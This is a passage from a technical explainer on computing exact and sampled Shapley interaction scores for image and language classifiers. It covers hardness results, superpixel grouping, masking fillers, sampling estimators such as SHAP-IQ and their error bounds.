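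Whether a compact chain exists depends on the model. If we split the features into two sets at some point in the chain, we can write v as a matrix with a row for each mask of one set and a column for each mask of the other. *TN-SHAP-G* proves that the chain's matrices at that point must be at least as large as the rank of this matrix. If v is the sum of separate contributions from the top and bottom halves of a picture, the rank is at most 2. If the halves interact in many independent ways, the rank can be as high as 2^98 for 196 patches. An image classifier combines evidence from the whole picture through many nonlinear layers, so nothing guarantees a low rank. Hasegawa and Okada acknowledge that the ranks may grow exponentially, and their result assumes a model that has already been converted.

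*SHAP Meets Tensor Networks* (Marzouk, Bassan and Katz, 2025) identifies width as the obstacle for binarized networks, which restrict their internal values to two levels. Exact Shapley values are tractable if the network's width is fixed, but they remain hard to compute for wide networks even when the number of layers is constant. Modern image classifiers are wide. *HarsanyiNet* (2023) avoids the problem with a network designed to produce its Shapley values in a single forward pass. This helps someone choosing a new model but doesn't explain an existing classifier.

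### Hardness results

The 2^d count assumes that we can only run the model. Complexity theorists have shown that for several common kinds of model, even access to the weights does not allow an efficient method that works in every case, unless widely held conjectures are false.

Most of these results concern single-feature Shapley values, but they carry over to both interaction indices. At k = 2, Faith-Shap scores yield the Shapley values in the same way as Shapley-Taylor scores do, by adding half of each pair score to the single score. By the closed form above, a feature's single score and r − 1 half pair scores from a group of r features add up to

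−2(r − 2) / (r(r + 1)) + 3(r − 1) / (r(r + 1)) = 1/r,

which is the feature's share under the Shapley value. Any efficient way to compute all the scores of either index would therefore also yield the Shapley values after a few additions.

*On the Tractability of SHAP Explanations* (2020) proves that when features are independent, computing Shapley values is as hard as computing the model's average output. One direction follows from efficiency, because subtracting the sum of the Shapley values from v(N) gives v(∅), which is the average output. The problem is easy for linear regression and single decision trees but #P-hard for networks with sigmoid activations, and even for logistic regression, which has no hidden layers. Logistic regression is hard because it turns a weighted sum into a probability. If v is the sum itself, the features don't interact and the Shapley values are easy to compute.

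*When is the Computation of a Feature Attribution Method Tractable?* (2025) gives the converse for interactions. If an index's weights depend only on the sizes of the group and the context, the score for a group of m out of d features can be computed from (d − m + 1)(m + 1) average outputs. For a pair among 196 patches, that is 585 averages. So if a model's average output is easy to compute for independent features, its pair scores are too.

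Replacing missing features with fixed values avoids averaging over inputs, but computing exact Shapley values can still be hard. Marzouk, Bassan and colleagues (2025), in *On the Computational Tractability of the (Many) Shapley Values*, prove this for sigmoid networks, recurrent networks with ReLUs, and tree ensembles that classify by majority vote. For the networks, they start from a voting game in which each player has a number of votes and a coalition wins if its votes reach a quota. Deciding whether a given player's votes can ever change the outcome is known to be hard. They build a network that reproduces the game, so that the player's Shapley value exceeds a certain threshold exactly when those votes can change the outcome.

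For tree ensembles, the proof encodes a logical formula with m conditions. Each of m trees votes yes if its own condition holds and one extra feature is present, and another m − 1 trees always vote no. A majority of the 2m − 1 trees therefore votes yes only when all m conditions hold and the extra feature is present. The extra feature has a positive Shapley value exactly when some assignment satisfies the whole formula. Deciding whether such an assignment exists is NP-hard, so computing the Shapley value is too. The same paper shows that if the ensemble reports the sum of its trees' outputs instead of the winning class, Shapley values can be computed in polynomial time.

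These results describe the worst case, and exact computation can be much easier for a particular network and input. Boetius and colleagues split the masks into branches according to which features are present, then use the network's weights to calculate upper and lower bounds on the output within each branch. When the bounds are equal, they don't need to run the masks in that branch one by one. For a convolutional network that classifies handwritten digits, they divided an image into an 8 by 8 grid and computed exact Shapley values for all 64 regions in 34 seconds. Running all 2^64 masks at 1,000 per second would take nearly 600 million years.

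The method succeeded because the output was constant across many masks, probably largely because a digit's background is already black and masking it with black changes nothing. Photographs have few such regions. On tabular data, the method computed exact values for up to 25 features. For a dataset with 60 features, it bounded each value to within 10% of the model's output in 13 seconds, but on three datasets with fewer features it found no tight bounds. It also computes only single-feature values. To bound a pair's derivative, it would have to combine the bounds of four outputs instead of two, which generally makes the result looser.

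## Grouping pixels into regions to make the count manageable

In the digit experiment, Boetius and colleagues scored 64 regions of the image instead of its individual pixels. With even fewer regions, any network can be run on every mask. Fourteen regions have 16,384 masks, which take about 16 seconds at the 1,000 model evaluations per second assumed above. The outputs then give the exact score of every group under every index.

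Regions also suit the way people reason about pictures, which is in terms of parts such as an ear or a wheel. A score for one pixel out of 50,176 would be of little use to them. Fourteen regions have 14 single scores and 91 pair scores, few enough to read. The scores contain no sampling error, and Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap still satisfy efficiency.

### Superpixels and patches

A superpixel is a group of nearby pixels with similar colours. SLIC, a widely used algorithm for finding superpixels, describes each pixel by five numbers, three for its colour and two for its position. It starts with a set of centres, assigns each pixel to the closest one, moves each centre to the average of its pixels, and repeats. Because closeness depends partly on colour, the borders tend to follow visible edges. Quickshift, another common algorithm, uses the same five numbers but looks for values around which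 many pixels cluster.

Patches are simpler because a fixed grid divides every picture the same way, regardless of what it shows. Vision transformers already use such a grid, and treating each block of neighbouring patches as a single player reduces the count further.

### Exact scores for benchmark images

The image game in *SHAP-IQ* uses ResNet-18, a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet collection of photographs. The researchers drew 50 ImageNet pictures at random, divided each into 14 superpixels with SLIC, and replaced removed superpixels with a mean value. They ran the network on every mask, about 819,000 evaluations in all. The main text gives the explained class as the true class, but the appendix gives it as the network's top prediction. The two differ for any picture the network misclassifies.

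The *shapiq* benchmark has a similar ResNet-18 game and two for a vision transformer, each with 30 instances:

| Model | Regions | Masks | Replacement for removed regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 14 superpixels | 16,384 | One shade of grey |
| Vision transformer | 9 patches | 512 | Mask token |
| Vision transformer | 16 patches | 65,536 | Mask token |

A mask token is a placeholder that replaces a patch's content in the transformer's input. The library stores the output for every mask, so researchers can read the values from a file in later studies instead of running the model again.

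Both projects built these games to test sampling methods against exact scores. The games show that exact scoring is feasible at this size, but not that 14 superpixels match the parts of a picture the network uses.

### What merging does to joint effects

Merging pixels into regions creates a new game, in which the value of a set of regions is the model's output when all their pixels are visible. Its Möbius coefficients follow directly from those of the pixel game:

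b(A) = Σ a(T), over all pixel groups T that touch every region in A and no other region.

The output on a mask is the sum of a(T) over all groups T of visible pixels. Each group touches exactly one set of regions, so we can sort the terms by that set.

When pixels are grouped into regions, a joint effect among pixels in the same region becomes part of that region's single effect. Suppose a picture has four pixels in a row, and the output is 1 if the middle two are visible and 0 otherwise. If the regions are {1, 2} and {3, 4}, the pair of regions scores 1 and each region alone scores 0. If the regions are {1}, {2, 3} and {4}, the middle region scores 1 and there are no interactions. Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap both give these scores at k = 2, and the explanations from both groupings are exact for the same model.

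Grouping 196 patches into 14 regions of 14 patches each hides the interactions between the 1,274 pairs of patches that share a region. These are only 7% of all pairs, but they probably include many of the strongest interactions, because edges and textures extend across neighbouring patches. The other 17,836 pairs are combined into 91 pairs of regions, with 196 patch pairs in each.

Grouping pixels into regions leaves out the interactions within each region. This is fine if the regions fit the question. Someone who asks how a cat's ears and muzzle work together doesn't need to know how the pixels of one ear combine. But low interaction scores between pairs of regions don't show that the model relies little on interactions overall.

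The number of regions also affects how credit is divided. Suppose a network recognizes an object only when two parts are both visible, and the algorithm splits one part into two pieces that are both necessary. The split raises that part's total Shapley value from 1/2 to 2/3. It also lowers the Shapley-Taylor score for the interaction between the original parts from 1 to 2/3, and the remaining 1/3 goes to the interaction between the two pieces. The part's total Banzhaf value stays at 1/2, but it would fall to 3/8 if the part were split into three necessary pieces.

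Coarser regions also put more weight on nearly complete contexts. With 14 regions, each pair has 12 others around it. Contexts with at least 11 of those visible get about 3% of the weight in a Shapley-Taylor pair score, 8% in Faith-Shap and 15% in the Shapley interaction index. With 196 patches, contexts about as complete get 1%, 3% and 10%. This is a small advantage of regions for someone interested in the nearly intact picture.

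Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025) give a reason these weights matter in *The Interaction Bottleneck of Deep Neural Networks*. They used image patches as players, filled removed patches with mean values, and averaged each pair's discrete derivative over contexts of the same size. In both convolutional networks and vision transformers, the averages were typically large when less than 10% or more than 90% of the image was visible, and much smaller when about half was visible. Because they averaged before taking magnitudes, positive and negative derivatives could cancel, so interactions in half-visible images may vary in sign rather than be weak.

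### How much the borders matter

Most of the evidence on region borders comes from LIME, a method that hides random sets of regions, fits a weighted linear model to the outputs, and uses the model's coefficients as scores. Kernel SHAP uses the same regression with different weights, chosen so that the coefficients estimate Shapley values. Any problem with the regions therefore affects both methods.

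*Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (Schallner, Rabold and colleagues, 2019) compared four superpixel algorithms on biological images and found that the parts LIME marked as relevant varied strongly with the algorithm. Quickshift agreed least with the areas a person had marked, and Compact-Watershed agreed most. *Segmentation and Smoothing Affect Explanation Quality* (Pihlgren and Främling, 2024) compared five scoring methods, including SHAP, and concluded that the division into regions and the smoothing of scores across their borders matter more than which method computes the scores.

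The most detailed measurements are for scanned documents. Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026), in *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, trained a ResNet-50 network to sort documents into 16 types and explained its predictions for invoices, budgets and forms. They compared superpixels with a plain grid and with boxes that text-recognition software had drawn around pieces of text. Consistency is the average rank correlation between the scores from repeated LIME runs, and fit is the share of variation in the outputs that the linear model captures:

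| Regions | Consistency | Fit |
|---|---|---|
| Quickshift superpixels | 0.432 | 0.389 |
| SLIC superpixels | 0.792 | 0.218 |
| Text boxes | 0.933 | 0.557 |
| 4 by 4 grid | 0.975 | 0.508 |

The consistency figures are weaker evidence against superpixels than they seem. Each compares runs on the same regions with different random masks, so it measures sampling error, which exact computation removes. Consistency also fell as the number of regions rose, whatever their shape. The fit of a model without interactions is more relevant. Even with only 16 grid cells, such a model missed about half of the variation, and the missed part consists entirely of joint effects between cells, which is a good reason to score pairs of regions.

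Their clearest evidence that region borders can change a conclusion comes from identification codes. Many documents in this dataset carry a printed code that reveals their type, and earlier studies found that classifiers rely on it and lose accuracy when it is obscured. With text boxes as regions, the code ranked as the most important region in 15 of 60 documents. With SLIC, it ranked in the top five in only five of those 15, and its average rank in the other ten was about 39. The superpixels had merged the small code with the background around it. The comparison is one-sided because it covers only documents where text boxes had ranked the code first, but independent evidence that classifiers use these codes makes the result convincing.

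This is a problem for exact computation. The SLIC ranks went as low as 71st, so at least some pages had more than 70 superpixels, far too many to list every mask. Even those superpixels were too coarse to isolate the code, and 14 SLIC superpixels would be coarser still.

One remedy is to draw better regions. *Beyond Pixels* (Knab, Marton and Bartelt, 2024) takes them from a large segmentation model trained to outline objects. In its example picture of a gorilla, the gorilla's region stood out clearly, and its score varied less over eight runs than with most other algorithms. Watershed regions were also fairly stable, but only because they were very broad. *LIMEcraft* (2021) lets users draw regions by hand, since an automatic superpixel may contain parts of different objects and its borders can shift when someone adds noise to the picture. *Owen-based Semantics and Hierarchy-Aware Explanation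 (O-Shap)* (2026) arranges meaningful regions in a hierarchy, and its example heatmaps look more coherent than those from a grid or SLIC.

Better outlines make explanations easier to read, but a network may not use the same parts of an image as a person. If a classifier identifies boats by the water around them, the explanation needs a region for the water. Text boxes worked on the documents because the shortcut happened to be a piece of text. These studies score regions one at a time, so they don't measure how much Shapley-Taylor or Faith-Shap pair scores change with the borders. The four-pixel example suggests that pair scores could change even more than single-region scores, since moving a border can remove an interaction completely.

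### Filling the holes

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so anyone removing a region must fill it with replacement values. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) calls the distortion these values cause missingness bias. In examples from *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025), ResNet-50 assigned masked pictures to plausible but wrong classes.

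A filler can also create an interaction. Suppose two regions each add 0.4 to a class score and don't interact, but filling both with grey makes the image look like fog, which the network associates with the class and scores at 0.3. The pair's discrete derivative is then 0.8 − 0.4 − 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.3, although the regions' contents have no joint effect.

Choosing another simple filler may not help. Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026), in *Inpainting Insights*, tried eight on a picture of an adhesive bandage, including black, the region's own mean colour and the mean colour of its neighbours. LIME did not rank the bandage as the most important region with any of them. LIME's default filler, the region's own mean colour, works particularly poorly with superpixels. They already have nearly uniform colours, so the filler may barely change them, and a region that looks the same when removed gets a score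 close to zero.

Lindl and colleagues instead used LaMa, an inpainting network that fills holes in an image with plausible content. To measure realism, they compared 10,000 real photographs with 50,000 altered ones using the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much two sets of images differ in an image network's internal features. The distance was 6.7 for LaMa, 30.5 for mean colours and 56.5 for DeepFill, an older inpainting network, so inpainting is not always more realistic than a flat colour.

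A realistic fill can also restore the object it was meant to remove. In one picture, LaMa repainted the rose hips that the mask was supposed to remove because a few of their pixels were left at the border. Widening the holes solved this, and in a similar example a margin of 8 pixels made the classifier's confidence drop sharply. The Fréchet distance can't detect such failures, because a network that perfectly restored every masked object would get an excellent score.

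Inpainting also changes the meaning of v. The painted content depends on the visible regions, so a region that the classifier ignores can still get a score by influencing what is painted in the hidden regions. It adds a run of the inpainting network for every mask, which comes to 16,384 runs for 14 regions.

Vision transformers process a picture as a set of patches with position codes, so a user can leave patches out without filling the gaps. In the examples where ResNet-50 failed, vision transformers that skipped the missing patches still predicted the correct class. This is the strongest reply to the objection about fillers, although the position codes of the remaining patches still reveal where the gap is, and perhaps the outline of the missing object. Skipping patches also doesn't help with convolutional networks, and the transformer games in *shapiq* use mask tokens instead.

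### Choosing a few features first

Another way to reduce the number of players is to keep the original features and score only the most promising ones. Dhamdhere and colleagues did this for their two language tasks. They first selected a small subset of influential words using Integrated Gradients, which averages the model's gradient along a straight line from a blank input to the real one. They then applied the exact Shapley-Taylor formula to those words.

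The first step scores words individually, so it can discard words that matter only together. Take the model

v = 0.5x₁ + 0.3x₂ + x₃ + x₄ − 2x₃x₄,

where each x is 1 if the feature is present and 0 if it is absent. The last three terms are the exclusive-or function. The gradient for feature 3 is 1 − 2x₄, which falls from 1 to −1 along the line and averages 0. Feature 4 gets 0 as well, while features 1 and 2 get 0.5 and 0.3. A user who keeps the top two features finds no interaction between them and never sees the pair {3, 4}, whose joint effect of −2 is the largest in the model.

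The same can happen with negation. In the "not bad" example, Integrated Gradients gives "bad" a score of 0, as the Shapley value does, so the selection could drop the word and lose the negation. Their method did find negation in a real review, but they report only pairs of words that passed the selection, so we can't tell from the results how many interactions it missed.

Another selection rule is to remove features one at a time from the full input. This would catch features 3 and 4 above, because removing either one raises the output from 0.8 to 1.8. But it would miss two features when either is enough on its own, because removing only one doesn't change the output.

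The user also has to decide whether to keep or remove the features that are not selected. If we select features 1 and 2 in the three-way AND game, the pair scores 1 when feature 3 is always kept and 0 when it is always removed. Neither matches the pair's Shapley-Taylor score in the full game, which is 1/3. Similarly, if we select 14 of a picture's 196 patches, we explain them either with the other 182 all present or with the other 182 all missing.

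### Patches and words together

Grouping pixels into regions reduces the count, but in some recent work the count is still too large for exact scores. *MultiSHAP* (Wang and Wang, 2025) explains models that answer questions about pictures or match pictures with captions. It divides each 224 by 224 pixel picture into 49 patches of 32 by 32 pixels and adds the words or word pieces of the text as further players. It replaces removed patches with zeros and removed words with mask tokens. The method scores only pairs of one patch and one piece of text, so it shows which part of the picture a word interacts with, but not how two patches interact.

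With 49 patches and 10 pieces of text, there are 2^59 possible masks, so Wang and Wang use a sample. They applied the method to 500 examples from each of four datasets and repeated this with three random seeds. They describe their sample as 128 permutations per example, but their published algorithm draws 128 subsets of the features uniformly at random and uses each subset to score the pairs of features missing from it. Any given pair is missing from about a quarter of the subsets, so its score is an average over about 32 of them. Because all subsets are equally likely, this average estimates the Banzhaf interaction index, although the paper's stated target is the Shapley interaction index. The paper also mentions balancing the sample by subset size, which would produce different weights. One example took 70 seconds on a laptop, so 500 would take almost ten hours.

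Wang and Wang summarize each example by dividing the sum of its positive pair scores by the sum of the absolute values of all its pair scores. In six illustrative question-answering cases, this ratio was 0.41 to 0.57 for the three correct answers and 0.42 to 0.62 for the three wrong ones, so it did not separate them. One model correctly answered "no" when asked whether both dogs in a picture were white, with a ratio of 0.41. Wang and Wang interpret the negative scores around the white dog as the model filtering out misleading evidence. They attribute a wrong answer in another case to positive scores around colourful objects in a refrigerator. Both interpretations are plausible, but they depend on already knowing whether the answer was right. A direct test of the second would be to paint over the colourful objects and check whether the model then answers correctly.

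## Sampling masks instead of listing them

Wang and Wang could not run their models on 2^59 masks, so they drew some at random and averaged the results. The same approach works for an image with 196 patches, because each pair score is an average over contexts and a random sample can estimate an average without the full list. Sampling lets the user make the features as small as they like, but it adds random error to every score. This error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many model evaluations.

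### Random orderings

Tsai and colleagues estimate Shapley-Taylor pair scores at k = 2 by averaging each pair's discrete derivative over a few random feature orderings instead of all d!. In each ordering, the context is still the set of features that come before both members of the pair.

A derivative takes four outputs, but pairs can share them. In the ordering 4, 2, 5, 1, 3, the pair {2, 1} has the context {4}, so it needs the outputs for {4}, {4, 2}, {4, 1} and {4, 2, 1}. The first two masks keep the first one or two features of the ordering, and many other pairs need them too. The pair {5, 1} also uses the last mask, because its context is {4, 2}. In total, an ordering needs the d + 1 masks that keep its first few features, from none to all, plus one mask per pair that keeps the context and the pair's later member. That makes

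1 + d + d(d − 1)/2

evaluations to update every pair once. For 196 patches this is 1 + 196 + 19,110 = 19,307, or about 19 seconds at 1,000 evaluations per second. Without sharing it would be 4 × 19,110 = 76,440. For 50,176 pixels, a single ordering takes 1.26 billion evaluations, or about two weeks.

One ordering gives a very rough estimate. In the three-way AND game, it gives one pair a score of 1 and the other two a score of 0, although the correct score for each pair is 1/3. After 100 orderings, the typical error is about 0.05. Joint effects that involve more features are harder to estimate. In an AND of 20 features, each pair's correct score is 1/190, and a pair receives credit in one ordering out of 190 on average. After 100 orderings, about 59% of the pairs still have an estimate of 0, and the rest have estimates of at least 0.01, almost twice the correct score.

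The estimates still add up correctly from the first ordering on, because each ordering divides the whole output among the groups. A user therefore can't judge how accurate the sampled scores are by checking that they satisfy efficiency.

Random orderings are less efficient for the Shapley interaction index than for Shapley-Taylor. The index treats the pair as one merged player, so an ordering is useful only for pairs whose members are next to each other. With 196 patches, one ordering takes 392 evaluations and updates 195 of the 19,110 pairs. Updating each pair once on average takes 98 orderings, or 38,416 evaluations, twice as many as for Shapley-Taylor.

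### Sampled regression

Faith-Shap offers another route because its scores are the solution of a least-squares problem. Instead of fitting the scores to v on every mask, we can fit them to v on a sample. Tsai and colleagues draw masks with probabilities proportional to Faith-Shap's own weights and minimize

Σ [ v(S) − (sum of the scores of all groups inside S) ]², over the sampled masks S,

while requiring an exact match on the empty and full masks. The squared errors need no further weights, since masks with a high weight already appear more often in the sample.

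Each sampled mask gives one equation. If a mask keeps 98 of 196 patches, its equation contains 98 single-patch scores and 4,753 pair scores. The fit solves all the equations together, so every evaluation can influence every score. With random orderings, a pair's estimate uses only the four outputs in its own context, even though other pairs' outputs might help estimate it.

But the fit needs enough equations to determine the scores. At k = 2, 196 patches give 19,307 unknowns, the same as the number of evaluations in one ordering. The two exact matches supply two equations, so the user needs at least 19,305 different sampled masks for the scores to have a unique solution. With fewer, infinitely many sets of scores match the sample perfectly, and the user needs an additional rule to choose among them.

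Tsai and colleagues use an L1 penalty, which adds a multiple of the sum of the scores' absolute values to the squared error. This pushes small scores to exactly zero. Their explanations of film reviews, including the score of +0.818 for "never" and "forgot", come from a penalized fit to 4,000 sampled masks per review.

Sampling in proportion to the weights also wastes evaluations on repeated masks. With 196 patches, about 17% of the draws keep either one patch or all but one. Only 392 such masks exist, so 10,000 draws would include each more than four times on average. *SHAP-IQ* reduces this repetition, both in its own method and in the regression it compares against, by running every mask of a given size once if the sample would be expected to include each at least once. It then samples only from the remaining sizes. With 10,000 evaluations, it would run the 392 masks once each and use the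 other 9,608 evaluations on masks that keep 2 to 194 patches.

### Evaluations needed for the same error

Tsai and colleagues measured how many evaluations each index needs before the mean squared error of its pair scores falls below 0.001, which corresponds to a typical error of about 0.03 per score. They used the 15-word film reviews and the 17-column bank marketing data for which they had exact scores. The models were BERT and a tree ensemble. The results are averages over 50 inputs and 20 random seeds:

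| Index and method | Reviews, 15 words | Bank data, 17 columns |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap, regression | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor, orderings | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index, orderings | 3,960 | 10,422 |
| All masks, for comparison | 32,768 | 131,072 |

All three methods need far fewer evaluations than there are masks. Faith-Shap needs the fewest, and that number hardly changes between the datasets, although the bank data has four times as many masks.

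The table compares indices and methods at the same time. Each estimate is compared with the exact scores of its own index, so the 887 evaluations produce good Faith-Shap scores but don't help compute Shapley-Taylor scores faster. Someone who prefers the meaning of Shapley-Taylor scores can't switch to the regression to save evaluations. The L1 penalty also helps Faith-Shap if most pairs barely interact, and the other two methods don't have this advantage.

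An error of 0.03 is small next to a score of 0.818, but 15 words have 105 pairs, and many of their scores may be smaller than the error. So Tsai and colleagues also checked how many of the ten strongest pairs each method found. Faith-Shap did best on this measure too, both here and on synthetic games with 70 and 90 features. Those games were sums of a few joint effects among at most 5 or 10 features, which suits a penalty that sets most scores to zero.

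The regression used about six or seven evaluations per unknown, but this ratio may be different for images. It depends on how much of v the pair scores leave unexplained, because the fit treats that part as noise, and an image classifier may have large joint effects among many patches. If the ratio stayed the same, 196 patches would take 110,000 to 140,000 evaluations, or about two minutes.

### One weighted sum for every index

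Orderings work for the two older indices and regression works for Faith-Shap. *SHAP-IQ* replaces both with a single estimator for any index that satisfies linearity, symmetry and the dummy axiom. Such an index is always a weighted sum of discrete derivatives. If w(t) is the weight it gives a context of t features, then

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T ∩ S|) × w(|T \ S|) × [ v(T) − v(∅) ], over all masks T.

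Here T ∩ S contains the group members that the mask keeps, and T \ S contains the other features it keeps. The sum has one term per mask because, as in the exact calculation, each mask appears exactly once in a group's derivatives. For a pair, the sign is positive if the mask keeps both members or neither, and negative if it keeps only one.

The three-feature majority vote shows how the sum works. At k = 2, Shapley-Taylor gives a pair's empty context a weight of 2/3 and the context with the third feature a weight of 1/3. Only the four masks with an output of 1 contribute to the score. For the pair {1, 2}, the mask {1, 2} contributes 2/3, {1, 3} and {2, 3} contribute −1/3 each, and the full mask contributes 1/3. The total is 1/3, which matches the score found earlier.

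To estimate the sum, we draw masks at random, divide each mask's term by the probability of drawing that mask, and average the results. The division exactly corrects for some masks being drawn more often than others, so the estimate is unbiased, meaning it is correct on average. Evaluating one mask updates the scores of all groups, whatever their size, because only the sign and weight of its term differ between groups. We don't have to solve any equations, and we can compute scores for just a few pairs if those are all we need.

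Unbiased estimates can still be far off. If we draw one of the majority vote's eight masks, each with equal probability, the estimate is 5.33, 2.67, 0 or −2.67, while the exact score is 0.33. The large positive and negative terms that cancel in the full sum cancel only approximately in a sample.

The formula subtracts v(∅) to reduce noise when masks are sampled. Over all masks, the signed weights add up to zero, so the subtraction doesn't change the exact score. In a sample, the weights usually don't add up to zero. Without the subtraction, a model whose output is always near 100 would therefore have much noisier estimates than one whose output is near 0, even if their interactions were identical.

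Since the estimate is an average of independent draws, the user can calculate its standard error from the same sample. This helps with large images, where exact scores aren't available for comparison. *SHAP-IQ* also uses Chebyshev's inequality to bound the error. If a single draw has variance σ², the probability that the average of m draws is off by more than ε is at most σ²/(mε²).

The estimates for Shapley-Taylor and the n-Shapley values add up to the right total as long as the method runs all the smallest and largest masks instead of sampling them, but the estimates for Faith-Shap generally don't. The method also estimates Faith-Shap's scores only for groups of size k, because the researchers had no formula in terms of discrete derivatives for the scores of smaller groups.

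### How well SHAP-IQ did

The researchers tested SHAP-IQ on 50 film reviews of 14 words, the 50 ImageNet pictures with 14 superpixels described earlier, and 50 synthetic games with 30 features. On the reviews and pictures, it estimated the Shapley interaction index more accurately than random orderings and found more of the ten strongest pairs and triples. It was also more accurate than random orderings for Shapley-Taylor scores of triples in the reviews. For Faith-Shap scores of those triples, regression was more accurate than SHAP-IQ.

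In the synthetic games, however, SHAP-IQ beat regression on Faith-Shap pair scores. Each game was a sum of 50 unanimity games on groups of up to 30 features. SHAP-IQ probably won because regression's error depends on the part of v that the scores can't reproduce, while SHAP-IQ's error depends on the size of v's outputs. Pair scores reproduce a joint effect among 20 features poorly, so regression loses much of its advantage in such games. Images could resemble either these games or the earlier case, where regression did better.

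The margin over random orderings comes partly from how the *SHAP-IQ* comparison counts evaluations. It counts them separately for every derivative, without sharing outputs between groups. For triples of 14 words, one ordering then takes 2,912 evaluations, so the largest budget of 16,384 allows only five orderings. With sharing, an ordering takes 470 evaluations and the same budget allows 34. The largest budget is also enough to compute the exact scores, because 14 features have 16,384 masks.

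SHAP-IQ can also run without random sampling, using only the masks it runs in full and leaving out the rest of the sum. This version is biased, but in experiments it was more accurate than the unbiased one for charts of n-Shapley values up to groups of four, because removing the random error improved accuracy more than leaving out terms reduced it.

### Stratification and regression for the older index

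Two methods from 2024 reduce the random error in different ways. *SVARM-IQ* uses stratification, dividing the masks into classes and estimating the average output of each class separately. For a given pair, the masks in a class have the same context size and keep the same members of the pair. These masks have the same sign and weight in the sum above, so only their average output matters. With 196 patches, each pair has 4 × 195 = 780 classes, and each sampled mask updates one class for every pair.

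A model with a constant output shows the benefit of stratification most clearly. For such a model, SHAP-IQ without the subtraction of v(∅) would give random nonzero scores, because some classes happen to get more draws than others. With stratification, every sampled class has the correct average, so the pair's score is exactly 0 if every class is sampled. But covering all 780 classes takes many samples, and the smallest classes contain a single mask. For example, only one mask keeps both members of a given pair and nothing else.

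KernelSHAP-IQ estimates the Shapley interaction index by regression. In 2023, *SHAP-IQ* described a least-squares form for this index or for Shapley-Taylor as unlikely to be found, but a year later the same group of researchers published one for the Shapley interaction index. According to Thies and colleagues, the method is accurate but slow, and it needs an impractical number of samples when there are many scores to fit. Their benchmark of 54 datasets includes image classifiers with 14 superpixels and with 16 or 20 regions. They report that KernelSHAP-IQ had the lowest error at large budgets among the methods that preceded theirs.

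All of these image tests use games small enough that exact scores are available. Thies and colleagues list every mask only for games with up to 25 features. They also explain CLIP, a model that matches pictures with text, using about 60 to 72 image patches and pieces of text as features. With that many features they can't measure the scores' error directly, so they check how well the explanation predicts the model's behaviour when features are added or removed. An explanation can do well on this test and still have inaccurate scores for many pairs.

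### How the error grows with the number of features

Thies and colleagues prove a bound on the variance of SHAP-IQ's type of estimator for the Shapley interaction index. They assume that the user first picks a mask size from 0 to d, all equally likely, and then a random mask of that size. If the outputs are never larger than M in absolute value and the user draws m masks, the variance of a group's score is at most a constant times

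M² × log d / m, for a single feature,

M² × d^(k−1) / m, for a group of k features, where k is at least 2.

For pairs, the bound grows in proportion to d. Going from 14 superpixels to 196 patches multiplies it by 14, and going from patches to 50,176 pixels multiplies it by another 256. For triples, these factors are 196 and 65,536.

This is an upper bound up to constants, so by itself it shows how the error can grow but not how many samples a given image needs. For pairs, the sum in their proof can be worked out exactly. It comes to 2(d + 1) + 4(d + 1)H/(d − 1), where H = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − 1), and this replaces the constant times d. If outputs lie between −1 and 1, the following numbers of evaluations are enough for a variance of 0.001, the error level in the comparison by Tsai and colleagues:

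| Features | Growth factor d | Factor with constants | Evaluations | Time at 1,000 per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 | 14 | 45 | 45,000 | 45 seconds |
| 196 | 196 | 418 | 418,000 | 7 minutes |
| 50,176 | 50,176 | 100,400 | 100 million | 28 hours |

The sampling guarantee doesn't help with 14 features, because running all 16,384 masks takes less computation and gives exact scores. But with 196 patches, sampling reduces the number of evaluations from about 10^59 to 418,000.

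Most of the growth comes from a few rare masks. In a pair's score, the empty context has a weight of 1/(d − 1), and computing its derivative requires the output when only the pair is visible. With 196 patches, the chance of drawing that mask is one in 3.8 million. Most samples of 418,000 masks don't include it, and when one does, the mask's output gets a large weight to make up for the samples that missed it. The same is true of the mask that hides only those two patches. Running every mask that shows 2 or 194 patches would take 38,220 evaluations but remove only about half of the variance, because masks that show 3 or 193 patches cause a milder form of the same problem. For Shapley-Taylor pair scores, the same calculation gives a leading term of 4d instead of 2d, because the empty context has twice the weight.

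Thies and colleagues also show that the bound can't be improved in general. Their example is a model that outputs 1 on every mask. Subtracting v(∅) would eliminate the variance in this example, but a model that outputs 0 for an empty picture and 1 whenever anything is visible has almost the same variance even after the subtraction. Real models may have much lower variance than this worst case.

The growth with d comes from using the same masks for every pair. If a user wants the score of only one pair and draws masks in proportion to their weights in that score, the variance is at most 16M²/m, however many features there are. With outputs between −1 and 1, 16,000 evaluations are enough for a variance of 0.001, even for two pixels among 50,176. Exact computation, by contrast, takes as many evaluations for one pair as for all of them. But repeating the sampling for each of the 19,110 pairs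 of patches would take 306 million evaluations, compared with 418,000 for shared masks.

### What sampling leaves to pay

Sampling removes the factor of 2^d from the number of model evaluations but doesn't reduce the number of scores. For pixels, each of the 100 million evaluations would have to update 1.26 billion pair scores, or about 10^17 updates in total. Faith-Shap's regression also still needs its full matrix.

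Sampling error can also be much larger than the scores themselves. If an index divides an output of 1 evenly among 19,110 pairs of patches, each pair gets about 0.00005, and an error of 0.03 is 600 times as large. By the bound above, reducing the error to the size of the score could take 1.5 × 10^11 evaluations, or almost five years. Ranking the pairs doesn't avoid the problem, because if the errors were roughly normal with a standard deviation of 0.03, the largest of 19,110 would be about 0.13 even if no pair interacted. A user who looks only at the strongest pairs should distrust scores below that level, or estimate the top pairs again with a fresh sample.

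Sampling alone thus works best when a few pairs have large scores. When credit is spread over thousands of pairs, the user must either sample a very large number of masks or make an assumption about v that reduces the remaining error. Because the variance bound depends on the size of the outputs, one way to use such an assumption is to sample a function with smaller outputs. Thies and colleagues first fit trees that imitate the model, then sample only the difference between the model and the trees, which is small if the trees are accurate.

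## Assuming structure: sparse effects and surrogate models

An image with 196 patches has about 10^59 masks, but the network's outputs on them may follow a much simpler pattern. If only a few hundred joint effects are large, a user can search for those and ignore the rest. If a smaller model, called a surrogate, can imitate the network on masked inputs, the user can compute the surrogate's scores exactly. Either approach can reduce the number of model evaluations to a few thousand or tens of thousands, but the accuracy of the scores depends on how well its assumption holds.

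### Sparse Fourier coefficients

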